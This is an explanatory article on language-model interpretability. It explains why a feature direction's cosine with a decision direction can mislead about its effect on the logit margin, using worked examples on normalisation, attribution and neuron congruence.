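# Cosine similarity and dot product in language model interpretability: why a direction can align with a decision and contribute little to it

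## Directions, angles and logits in a language model

Cosine similarity and the dot product both compare vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use both on the vectors inside language models. The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, while the dot product also grows with their lengths. Researchers usually describe a concept inside a model as a direction and often compare directions by cosine, but the concept's effect on the output is a dot product. A concept's vector can therefore align almost exactly with the direction of a decision and barely affect the decision, because the vector is short. A long vector can determine the decision even when it is nearly perpendicular to that direction.

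A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model holds a vector for each token in the text and updates it layer by layer. A token's vector at one layer is its state, also called the hidden state or the residual stream activation. The number of entries in a state is the model's dimension, d. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a dimension of 4,096.

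### Norm, dot product, cosine and projection

Two dimensions are enough for the definitions. Take the vectors h = (3, 4) and w = (2, 0).

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of h is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the norm of w is 2. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine, 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The projection of h onto w is the signed length of h's component along w, which equals the norm of h times the cosine, 5 × 0.6 = 3.

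Now stretch w tenfold, to (20, 0). The dot product rises to 60, but the cosine stays at 0.6 and the projection of h onto w stays at 3. Stretching h tenfold instead raises both the dot product and the projection tenfold, and again leaves the cosine alone. In general

$$h \cdot w = \|h\|\,\|w\|\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so a cosine is what remains of a dot product after someone has divided both lengths out.

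### How a state becomes a probability

A token's state starts as an embedding, a vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on one token's state at a time. Each block computes a vector from the current state and adds it to that state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the state at any layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Much later work relies on this result. In Llama-3-8B, the last state is a sum of 65 vectors, one embedding and two additions from each of the 32 layers.

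The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, points out that adding a vector at one layer changes the input to every later block, and the blocks' outputs then change non-linearly. A term's dot product with a vector at the end of the model therefore measures only the term's direct effect, not its effect through later layers.

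A normalisation layer sits between the state and each block. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) give a geometric description of the older type, LayerNorm. It removes the part of the state that lies along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), rescales the rest to norm 1, multiplies it by √d, and then applies a learned scaling and shift to each entry. RMSNorm, which Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, call the de facto standard, skips the removal and keeps the rescaling. With d = 4,096, every state has norm 64 after the rescaling step. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that the norms of states grew from layer to layer, with a wide spread, and that normalisation undid most of this. The learned scaling changed the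 norms only slightly.

After normalisation, doubling every entry of the state leaves the next block's input nearly unchanged. A component's length relative to the rest of the state still matters, because doubling one of the vectors in the sum turns the whole state towards that vector. For example, if (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), doubling the second vector gives (3, 8), which increases the state's angle to the first axis from 53 to 69 degrees.

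After the last layer and a final normalisation, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each token has an unembedding, a vector with the same number of entries as the state, and the dot product of state and unembedding is the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. In the notation of Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, with f(x) for the final state on input x and g(y) for the unembedding of token y,

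$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

The softmax denominator is the same for all tokens, so the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second.

Since the final state is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every block that wrote to the state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to measure how much each component adds directly to a prediction. The method, direct logit attribution, has to simplify by treating the divisor in the final normalisation as a constant. A related tool, the logit lens, scores the state of an inner layer with the unembeddings that the model uses at the end. *Agentic Large Language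 Models* (2026) presents these scores as the model's tentative prediction at that layer. This interpretation needs experimental support, because nothing in the architecture makes the path from a middle layer to the last one linear, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues.

### The margin and the decision direction

Many experiments compare two answers by measuring the margin, which is the logit of one minus the logit of the other. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct classify factual statements and used logit(True) − logit(False). A positive margin means that "True" is more probable than "False", and an intervention flips the answer when it changes the margin's sign.

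At the last layer the margin is a single dot product. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the unembeddings of the two answers and h is the final state as it leaves normalisation, then

$$h\cdot u_A - h\cdot u_B = h\cdot(u_A - u_B).$$

The difference $u_A - u_B$ is the decision direction, the direction along which the margin rises. Suppose a toy model has the unembedding (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no", and its final state is (3, 4). The logits are 13 and 7, the margin is 6, and "yes" is e⁶ ≈ 403 times as probable as "no". The decision direction is (2, 0), the vector w from above. The larger entry of the state, 4, does not affect the choice because it adds 4 to both logits.

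No such difference is available at an inner layer, because further blocks stand between the state and the logits. Researchers instead use the gradient of the margin, a vector that lists how fast the margin rises when each entry of the state rises slightly. This gradient is specific to one prompt and accurate only for small changes. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) computed such directions by working backwards through the model's weights from a logit difference such as " she" minus " he". The directions they computed with and without LayerNorm had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, so LayerNorm barely changed the direction. However, the gradient's length depends on the norm of the state that enters LayerNorm. Researchers can therefore leave LayerNorm out when they compare only angles, but not when they measure the size of an effect.

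A component's contribution is the amount it adds to the margin, which is its dot product with the decision direction. For a feature, this equals its coefficient times the norms of the feature direction and the decision direction, times the cosine of the angle between them.

### Where feature directions come from

A feature direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept, such as "this statement is true" or "this text is French". The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts in this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives its usual form, in which each linear feature has a direction in the space of states. In a given state, a coefficient multiplies the direction and measures how strongly the feature is present. The coefficient varies across prompts and tokens, while the direction stays the same.

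A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to distinguish states with some property from states without it. Its weight vector is the direction. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) uses a logistic regression to separate prompts that ask whether a true claim is correct from prompts that ask the same about a false claim. The regression's inputs are sparse autoencoder coefficients, not raw states. Dividing its weights by their norm gives a truth direction of length 1.

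The difference of means needs no training. A researcher averages the states from prompts that have the property, averages the states from prompts that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other. The length of the resulting vector is the distance between the two averages, and rescaling the vector to length 1 discards this useful information.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each state as a weighted sum of a few feature directions. It is trained without labels to reconstruct states accurately from few active features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each direction represents. The autoencoders in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) have 4,096 directions, of which 64 are active at a time. The reconstruction is approximate. For the 16,384-feature autoencoder that Tiwari and colleagues used, the rebuilt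 states had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals.

### What counts as a high cosine

Two random directions often have a large cosine in a plane, but almost never in thousands of dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical size from symmetry. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. The average cosine is zero because positive and negative values are equally likely.

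The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.051 for 384 dimensions and 0.036 for 768. For 768 dimensions, more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within ±0.108, according to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). For 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 in such a model is almost 13 times that value, and random pairs almost never have one that large. Still, a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2 to some direction has a component of length 0.2 along that direction and one of length 0.98 at right angles to it, so only 4% of its squared length lies along the direction.

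The figure of 1/√d applies to one pair of random directions, and searching through many pairs raises the chance level. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares two sets of feature directions in 3,584 dimensions, one for the effect of fine-tuning and one for the base model, and reports the best match in one set for each direction in the other. The mean best match is about 0.071. The paper compares this with an expected value of about zero, which applies to a single pair, and calls the alignment weak but non-zero. If the searched set has 16,384 directions, the size the paper gives for the other set, the best of 16,384 random candidates would typically reach about 0.066. The paper's medians lie between 0.065 and 0.067, so the alignment may well be due entirely to chance.

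*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) finds that the cosines between input token embeddings are mostly positive in almost all the models it covers, sometimes by a wide margin, so these vectors are not randomly oriented. The answer states in the model that *Bongard* (2026) examines are much closer together, because they all share one dominant direction. Related states had an average cosine of 0.9949 and unrelated ones 0.9929, so a cosine of 0.99 between two of these states is not evidence that they are related. The meaning of a given cosine can also differ between models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), which compares text encoders (models that turn whole sentences into vectors), human similarity ratings for sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 averaged 0.70 to 0.76 for three encoders and about 0.2 for two others.

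A baseline from the same model, or at least a simulated one of the right kind, is therefore safer than the formula. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares multidimensional subspaces and uses random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. The average angle between the random subspaces is 88.7 degrees, and only angles clearly below this are treated as a sign of shared structure.

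### Four cosines that support different claims

Papers use "alignment" for cosines between different pairs of vectors. One is the cosine between a feature direction and the decision direction. It measures how much a push along the feature would move the margin per unit of length. At a cosine of 0.9, a push of length 1 moves the state 0.9 along the decision direction. The cosine does not depend on the feature's coefficient, so it is the same on a prompt where the feature is absent.

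The cosine between a state and a feature direction can support a claim that the feature is present in the state. At a cosine of 0.2, a normalised state of norm 64 has a projection of 12.8 along the feature direction, which may be large. But if the feature direction is orthogonal to the decision direction, that projection contributes nothing to the margin.

Researchers also compare two estimates of a direction, such as a probe's weights and a direction from a sparse autoencoder. A high cosine similarity is evidence that the two methods have found the same thing, but it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on it. Tiwari and colleagues ranked autoencoder features once by their dot product with a truth probe and once by the sensitivity of the True/False margin to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though that is well above the 0.61 expected by chance. A low cosine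 similarity can also mislead. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that recovers its coefficient can be almost orthogonal, unless both have norms near 1. For example, if a feature adds c × (1, 0) to the state, the dot product with (1, 10) returns exactly c, even though the cosine between the two vectors is only about 0.1.

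The cosine between two unembeddings describes the angle between two of the model's output vectors. Nielsen proves that, for every model with a softmax output, a high cosine does not imply similar probabilities, so a cosine of 0.95 between "dog" and "cat" does not show that the model gives the two words similar probabilities. In the toy model above, the unembeddings for "yes" and "no" have a cosine of 0.89, but the state (3, 4) makes one answer 403 times as probable as the other.

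## How a feature can align with a decision and barely affect it

The effect of a feature on a decision is a product of four numbers, and the cosine is only one of them.

### The contribution formula

Take the final state h as it leaves normalisation, and write it as a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each multiplied by its coefficient $a_i$. The margin is the dot product of h with the decision direction w, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

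$$h\cdot w=\sum_i a_i\,(v_i\cdot w)=\sum_i a_i\,\|v_i\|\,\|w\|\cos\theta_i .$$

Each term is the contribution of one feature. The norm of w is the same in every term, so it doesn't affect which feature contributes most. The coefficient and the norm of $v_i$ matter only through their product, because doubling $v_i$ and halving the coefficient gives the same vector. The size of that product is the length of the vector the feature adds to the state. The effects of two features can therefore differ because of this length or the cosine, and the cosine alone doesn't include the length.

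Suppose that the decision direction has norm 2 and that the state is the sum of three components.

| Component | Length | Cosine with decision direction | Contribution | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 3.60 |
| B | 20 | 0.15 | 6.00 | −1.86 |
| C | 12 | −0.1 | −2.40 | 6.54 |

The margin is 4.14, which makes the first answer 63 times as probable as its rival. Component A points within 26 degrees of the decision direction, but without it the first answer is still 37 times as probable as the rival. B is 81 degrees away, but removing it makes the rival about six times as probable as the first answer. B has a sixth of A's cosine but is 67 times as long, so it contributes eleven times as much to the margin. C is almost perpendicular to the decision direction, yet it reduces the margin by more than four times the amount A adds.

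B's cosine of 0.15 is almost ten times the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but someone who sorts features by angle could still discard B and keep A. If the parts of A, B and C perpendicular to the decision direction are also perpendicular to one another, the whole state has norm 23.2 and a cosine of 0.09 with the decision direction, which is even lower than B's.

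The last column of the table subtracts one component and leaves the others unchanged. An ablation can instead delete everything in the state along a direction, which may change the margin by more or less than the feature's contribution. He, Shen and colleagues measured this difference in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026). They trained sparse autoencoders on a model's unembeddings instead of its states, so the autoencoders' features add up to the decision direction. A feature's contribution is its coefficient in the decision direction times the projection of the state onto the feature. For a prompt about a programmer filing a report after a crash, Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The features' contributions added up to 20.43, and the part that the autoencoder could not reconstruct contributed −0.06.

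When features overlap, deleting one can change the margin by a different amount than that feature contributes. Suppose the decision direction is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4), and the state's projection onto (1, 0) is 1. The first feature contributes 2, but deleting the state's component along (1, 0) lowers the margin by 5, because the second feature also lies partly along that axis. He et al. deleted the ten largest contributors for each of many margins in six models and compared the drops in margin with the contributions. The drops correlated closely with the contributions, with r² between 0.83 and 0.93. They were also about equal in size on Ministral-3-8B, but on three Qwen3.5 models the drops were typically 34 to 69% larger. A follow-up on two of the Qwen models attributed the excess to overlap.

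### The part that both answers share

A feature can have a large coefficient, align well with an answer's unembedding and still contribute nothing to the margin. For example, if the two answers have the unembeddings (4, 3) and (4, −3), both of norm 5, a feature along (1, 0) has a dot product of 4 and a cosine of 0.8 with each. At a coefficient of 10, it raises both logits by 40 and leaves the margin unchanged, because the decision direction, (0, 6), is at right angles to the feature.

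A feature along (0, 1) has a lower cosine with the first answer, 0.6, but adds 6 to the margin for every unit of its coefficient. If we ranked the two features by their cosine with the first answer, the one that adds nothing to the margin would come first.

The shared direction does affect the output. If a third token has the unembedding (0, 5), the feature along (1, 0) raises the logits of both answers by 4 per unit relative to that token's logit. It helps make the next token one of the two answers but doesn't affect which one. A feature for "an indefinite article comes next" could work like this for " a" and " an".

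In real models, some of this shared part is common to the whole vocabulary. He et al. write every unembedding as the average unembedding, plus a weighted sum of features that different tokens can share, plus a remainder. In a margin, one token enters with weight +1 and the other with −1, so the average cancels. The average doesn't affect a single token's probability either, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) therefore subtracts the average from the target token's unembedding before computing contributions. If the vocabulary contains only the two answers above, the average is (4, 0) and the centred unembeddings are (0, 3) and (0, −3). Centring reduces the cosine between the feature along (1, 0) and each unembedding from 0.8 to 0, but changes no probabilities.

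### Why length still matters after normalisation

Normalisation rescales every state to a standard size, so only the direction of the whole state matters. The sizes of its components still matter, which researchers sometimes overlook.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the exact formula for a model with RMSNorm. Let x be the final state before normalisation, the sum of components $c_i$, and let ρ be the root mean square of its entries, which equals ‖x‖/√d. With the learned scaling included in the decision direction w,

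$$\text{margin}=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i w\cdot c_i .$$

Every component has the same divisor, ρ. Doubling the whole state doubles each dot product and ρ, so the margin, the contributions and their ranking stay the same. Gao and Gao checked the formula against the margins that Qwen3-4B-Base produced and found a mean error of 0.045 nats. Nats measure differences in logits or log-probabilities, and a margin of 1 nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e.

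Replacing ρ by ‖x‖/√d turns the formula into a statement about angles:

$$\text{margin}=\sqrt d\,\|w\|\cos(x,w),\qquad \text{contribution of }c_i=\sqrt d\,\|w\|\,\frac{\|c_i\|}{\|x\|}\cos(c_i,w).$$

For a given pair of answers, the margin depends only on the cosine between the whole state and the decision direction, while a component's contribution depends on its own cosine with that direction and its length relative to the state's.

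Suppose a component of length 3 lies exactly along the decision direction, and the rest of the state has length 4 and is orthogonal to it. The full state then has length 5 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with the decision direction. If the component doubles to 6, the full state has length √(36 + 16) ≈ 7.2 and a cosine of 0.83. The component's own cosine is 1 in both cases, but its added length turns the full state toward the decision direction. Doubling the rest as well restores the cosine of 0.6. When only the component doubles, the margin grows by just 39%, because it is divided by the length of the full state, which also grows.

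The part of the state orthogonal to the decision direction also affects the margin, because normalisation divides by the length of the whole state. If that part grows from 4 to 8 while the component along the decision direction stays at 3, the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.35 and the model becomes less confident. This cannot flip the answer, since dividing by a positive number never changes the margin's sign. In the worked example, removing B shortens the state from 23.2 to about 12.0. If the model then normalises the shortened state again, the margin changes from −1.86 to −3.6, and the rival still wins.

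Direct logit attribution avoids this complication by holding the divisor constant. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, this gives an exact decomposition of the margin. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does the same for LayerNorm and calls the result an approximate reconstruction of the logit.

Treating the normalisation divisor as fixed can make a component appear to contribute to the margin when removing it would change nothing. Let the state be (3, 4) and the decision direction (1, 0). The component (0.3, 0.4) has a positive dot product with the decision direction, but it lies along the state itself. Removing it leaves (2.7, 3.6), which has the same direction as the original state and therefore the same margin after normalisation. The gradient of the normalised margin is proportional to the part of the decision direction that is perpendicular to the state,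 here (0.64, −0.48). The dot product of that part with (0.3, 0.4) is zero, so the gradient correctly shows no contribution from the component.

The correction is larger when the state aligns more closely with the decision. In the worked example the cosine is 0.09, and removing the part along the state turns the decision direction by only about five degrees. Dunefsky and Cohan, who found that LayerNorm barely turned their directions, also proved that the expected angle between a random direction and its gradient through LayerNorm is below about 2.5 degrees at 2,048 dimensions. But *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in a video model, reports that the part along the state made up 32 to 44% of the direction that the classifier used, so leaving out normalisation would be a serious error there.

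Normalisation also complicates comparisons of coefficients. A sparse autoencoder usually computes a coefficient from a dot product with the state, so a state twice as long gives roughly twice the coefficient, even though the next layer receives the same normalised input. Comparing a feature's coefficients between states with different norms therefore requires dividing each coefficient by the norm of its state. *Size Doesn't Matter* replaces the dot product with a learned blend of cosine and magnitude. Training could have recovered the plain dot product from this blend but never did.

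A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a component's contribution is at most its length times ‖w‖/ρ, however well it aligns. Gao and Gao apply this limit to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Their prompts contain example sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Individual heads already attended more to the labels of matching examples, so they had the relevant information, but each head's output was too small to decide the answer alone.

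That is a bound, and the accompanying ablation supports it only weakly. Removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions was predicted to lower a margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5. The margin fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval that included zero.

### The learned scaling changes angles

A normalisation layer divides the state by its size, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Unless all the gains are equal, this multiplication changes the state's direction as well as its length.

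Suppose the difference between two unembeddings is (1, 1) and the gains are (3, 1). A feature along (1, −1) is orthogonal to the difference but still affects the decision, because the gains turn it into (3, −1), which adds 2 to the margin before the division by ρ. The correct decision direction for states before the gain is (3, 1), the entry-by-entry product of the gains and the difference, and its cosine with the feature is 0.45. Gao and Gao include the gains in the direction this way, as does *Every Component Is a Lookup*.

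A researcher can apply the gains to the state or to the decision direction. The dot product is the same either way, but the cosine may differ. For example, a feature along (1, 0) contributes 3 in both cases. If the gains multiply the feature, it becomes (3, 0), and its cosine with the decision direction (1, 1) is 0.71. If they multiply the decision direction instead, it becomes (3, 1), and its cosine with the feature is 0.95. A reported cosine is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies which vector the gains multiply.

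In some models this makes little difference. Dunefsky and Cohan found that most gains within a LayerNorm of GPT-Neo-1.3B were close to one another, with an average variance of 0.008, and treated them as a single constant. That measurement covers one model, and multiplying by the actual gains takes little compute.

### The decision direction at an inner layer

At an inner layer, the gradient g of the margin takes the place of w. Adding a small vector δ to the state h changes the margin by approximately the dot product of g and δ:

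$$\text{margin}(h+\delta)\approx \text{margin}(h)+g\cdot\delta .$$

The contribution formula still has four factors, but the length of g and its angle to a feature can both change between prompts. The length also depends on the layer. Dunefsky and Cohan show that the gradient through a LayerNorm is roughly inversely proportional to the norm of the input state. All else equal, a push of length 5 affects a state of norm 1,000 about a tenth as much as a state of norm 100.

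A feature can also have a large effect on the margin even where the gradient along it is zero. Suppose a later block adds 5 to the margin for every unit by which the state's projection onto a feature exceeds 1, and adds nothing below that threshold. At a projection of 0.5, the gradient has no component along the feature, so their cosine is zero. Pushing the state by 2 along the feature raises the projection to 2.5, which adds 7.5 to the margin.

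Dunefsky and Cohan reduce this risk by choosing where to take the gradient of a feedforward block. They find one input that favours the first answer and one that favours the second. For example, they use a female name and a male name when the answers are " her" and " him". They then look for the point on the line between the two inputs where the block favours neither answer, and take the gradient there. *READ* instead averages the gradient over a block's whole step, because those steps are not small. The median block in its video model moved the state by 23.8% of the state's length, and the first block moved it by 97%.

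A feature can also affect the output indirectly, through later blocks. A feature orthogonal to the difference of unembeddings may still determine the answer, because a later block detects it and writes a vector that aligns with that difference. Unlike the last layer's decision direction, the gradient includes these indirect effects, to the extent that the effects of small changes predict the effects of large ones.

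Gao and Gao separated these routes experimentally. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in the class of one example sentence. In Qwen, with rare words as labels, this difference changed the margin by −1.80 nats. Copying the outputs of twenty heads from one prompt's run into the other's changed it by −1.08. This effect shrank to −0.81 when they also held the inputs of the attention heads in the last six layers fixed, and to −0.39 when they held the inputs of the feedforward blocks in those layers fixed as well. So only about a third of the heads' effect reached the logits directly. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding these inputs fixed removed none of the effect, so direct contributions may capture most of a head's influence in one model and a minority of it in another.

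A large contribution can also have little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues traced contributions back through GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to name the correct one of two people. First-layer components scored high on these sentences, but they also scored high on control sentences without the task, much as a constant offset would. Comparing contributions across prompts reveals such cases.

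### The neuron that predicts " an"

The choice between dot product and cosine came up in a study of a single neuron, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023), which examined how GPT-2 Large chooses between " a" and " an". A neuron in a feedforward block computes one number, its activation, from the normalised state. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the state. The activation is thus a coefficient, and the output vector is a feature direction.

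They used a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, and the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Changing the apple tree to a lemon tree made the model prefer " a". They then ran the lemon prompt while setting one neuron at a time to its activation from the apple prompt. Setting neuron 892 in layer 31 this way recovered 50% of the original margin between " an" and " a". Restoring the whole feedforward block recovered 49%, so the other neurons in the block added nothing on balance.

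Miller and Neo next computed the congruence of every neuron, their term for the dot product of its output vector with the vector for " an". Neuron 892 had by far the highest congruence. On a larger set of texts, the model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, until " an" was always the top prediction. The neuron's output vector and its cosine with " an" were the same at all these positions, while its activation, the coefficient that scales the vector, varied.

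A commenter on the post asked why they had not used cosine similarity, since the length of a neuron's output vector is fairly arbitrary. They replied with an example of two neurons whose output vectors both point exactly along " an". Both have a cosine similarity of 1 with that direction, but if one vector is ten times as long, its neuron adds ten times as much to the logit. This holds if the two neurons have equal activations.

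The commenter's objection concerns activations. Congruence measures a neuron's effect per unit of activation, so a neuron with small output weights may still have a large effect if its activations are large. A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or proportional to its input, so multiplying its input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output vector by ten leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. This rescaling reduces congruence tenfold but leaves the cosine at 1. In GPT-2, which uses a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU, the rescaling preserves behaviour only approximately. Multiplying congruence by the neuron's activation on a given prompt solves the problem, because the product is the neuron's direct contribution to the logit and the rescaling does not change it.

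A neuron's congruence with one token also doesn't determine how much it contributes to a choice between two. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 has the highest congruence with " though", but on real text it also activates before " however", with which its congruence is also high. Much of its output therefore raises both logits together, as the feature along (1, 0) did above, and contributes little to the choice between the two words. Conversely, as Miller and Neo note, a neuron could have raised the margin of " an" over " a" without any congruence with " an", either by lowering the logit of " a" or by acting through a neuron in a later layer.

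### Directions computed from the weights

Congruence compares an output vector with a token. Dunefsky and Cohan's observable propagation instead works backwards from a given margin to find the vector in an earlier state that would move it. For the margin between " she" and " he", it starts with a list of weights over the vocabulary, with +1 for " she", −1 for " he" and 0 for everything else. Multiplying this list by the unembedding matrix gives the decision direction at the last layer. An attention head multiplies the states it attends to by a fixed matrix, so multiplying the decision direction by the transpose of that matrix gives a vector y for the head's input. If x is the input, the head's direct contribution to the margin is the attention weight times x · y, up to the scale that normalisation sets. For feedforward blocks, the method uses the gradient.

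Dunefsky and Cohan computed these vectors for every head of GPT-Neo-1.3B, once for " she" against " he" and once for " her" against " him". For four heads the two vectors had cosines between 0.935 and 0.988, which suggests that each head uses the same information for both pronouns. The cosine does not give the relative size of the two effects, so they defined a coupling coefficient that keeps the lengths:

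$$C(y_1,y_2)=\frac{y_1\cdot y_2}{\|y_1\|^2}=\frac{\|y_2\|}{\|y_1\|}\cos\theta .$$

If a state has a dot product of k with $y_1$ and is otherwise random, its expected dot product with $y_2$ is kC. For head 14 in layer 17, C was 0.71. On about a million tokens of text, the slope of the best-fitting line between the two dot products was 0.77.

The cosine determines how closely individual states follow that line. For example, if two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.988, and a state of norm 45.3 in 2,048 dimensions has a dot product of 5 with the first, the theorem gives an expected dot product of 4.94 with the second. For random states, the standard deviation is only about 0.15, but the possible values range from −1.95 to 11.8, so even at this cosine some states would favour opposite answers in the two tasks. The spread for real text was between that of random states and the full possible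 range, with an r² of 0.96 for the head with a cosine of 0.988 and 0.82 for the one with 0.935.

Dunefsky and Cohan also tested whether the heads with the longest vectors have the largest effects. They measured a head's effect by replacing its output with its output on a prompt with a name of the other gender and recording the change in the margin. Three of the four heads with the longest " she"/" he" vectors had the three largest effects. The exception, head 11 in layer 18, had the longest vector, with a norm of 237, and its vectors for the two pronoun pairs had a cosine of 0.983, but it was not among the four most influential heads for either pair. Head 14 in layer 17, whose vector had a norm of 236, changed the " she"/" he" margin by 5.0. The fourth-ranked head changed it by only 0.58, so head 11 changed it by no more than that. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that attention may explain the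 exception. If a head's attention weight on the name is close to zero, so is its contribution, whatever the length and angle of its vector.

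## What proofs show about cosine similarity

Two language models can give the same probabilities on every text even though the cosines between their internal vectors differ, so a cosine that differs between them can't explain either model's outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues therefore start from the principle that a measure of similarity should stay the same under any change that leaves the model's probabilities alone. The cosine between two unembeddings fails this test because adding the same vector to every unembedding changes the cosine but not the probabilities. The cosine between a state and a decision direction stays the same under that addition, but it can change if we stretch the states and adjust the unembeddings to keep the probabilities the same.

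### Adding one vector to every unembedding

Nielsen's proof about unembeddings constructs a second model with the same outputs but different cosines. Adding a vector β to every unembedding adds the same number, h · β, to every logit, so the probabilities stay the same while the angles between the unembeddings change.

The unembeddings (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to both gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which have a cosine of −1. Adding (−1.5, 0) to both of the original vectors gives (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), which have a cosine of 1. For the state (2, 1), the margin between the two tokens is 0.5 in all three versions.

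Adding the same vector to every unembedding can make the cosine similarity between any two distinct unembeddings -1 or 1. The shift has the same effect as moving the origin, and the cosine depends on the angle between the two points as seen from the origin. The cosine is -1 if the origin is halfway between the points, since they then lie in opposite directions, and 1 if the origin is on the same line but beyond both, since they then lie in the same direction.

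The theorem covers the cosine between two unembeddings. It doesn't apply to the cosine between a state and a decision direction, because the shift cancels in a difference:

$$(u_A+\beta)-(u_B+\beta)=u_A-u_B .$$

In the example, the difference is (0.5, −0.5) before and after either shift. A shift can still change any comparison with a single token's unembedding, even a dot product, such as Miller and Neo's ranking of neurons by congruence with " an". Shifting by β adds v · β to the congruence of a neuron with output vector v. This amount differs between neurons, so the shift can reorder the ranking. The shift would not change a neuron's dot product with the difference between " an" and " a".

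### Centring and unit length

Subtracting the average unembedding from every unembedding removes the ambiguity. A shift adds β to each unembedding and to the average, so the subtraction cancels it, and all shifted versions of a model have the same centred cosines. But Nielsen also shows that two tokens with a low centred cosine can both have high probability on the same input. Giving all unembeddings the same length doesn't guarantee a link between cosine and probability either.

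An example with four tokens shows why. The unembeddings below each have length 1, their mean is zero, and the state is (0, 50).

| Token | Unembedding | Cosine with A | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.995, 0.1) | 1 | 5 | 0.49998 |
| B | (0.995, −0.1) | 0.98 | −5 | 0.00002 |
| C | (−0.995, 0.1) | −0.98 | 5 | 0.49998 |
| D | (−0.995, −0.1) | −1 | −5 | 0.00002 |

Although A is almost parallel to B and almost opposite to C, it is about 22,000 times as probable as B and has the same probability as C. The state lies entirely along the second axis, where A has the same value as C but differs from B by 0.2. The state is long enough to turn that difference into a logit margin of 10.

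### What cosines between unembeddings do determine

In the ICML workshop paper *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, Nielsen and Grivas (2026) extended the result and found that what can be inferred from the cosine similarity of unembeddings depends on the classifier. A sigmoid classifier decides separately whether each label applies, so it can assign several labels to one input. If it accepts a label whenever the logit is positive, only the direction of the unembedding matters for that decision. The cosines between all pairs of unembeddings then determine which combinations of labels the classifier can produce.

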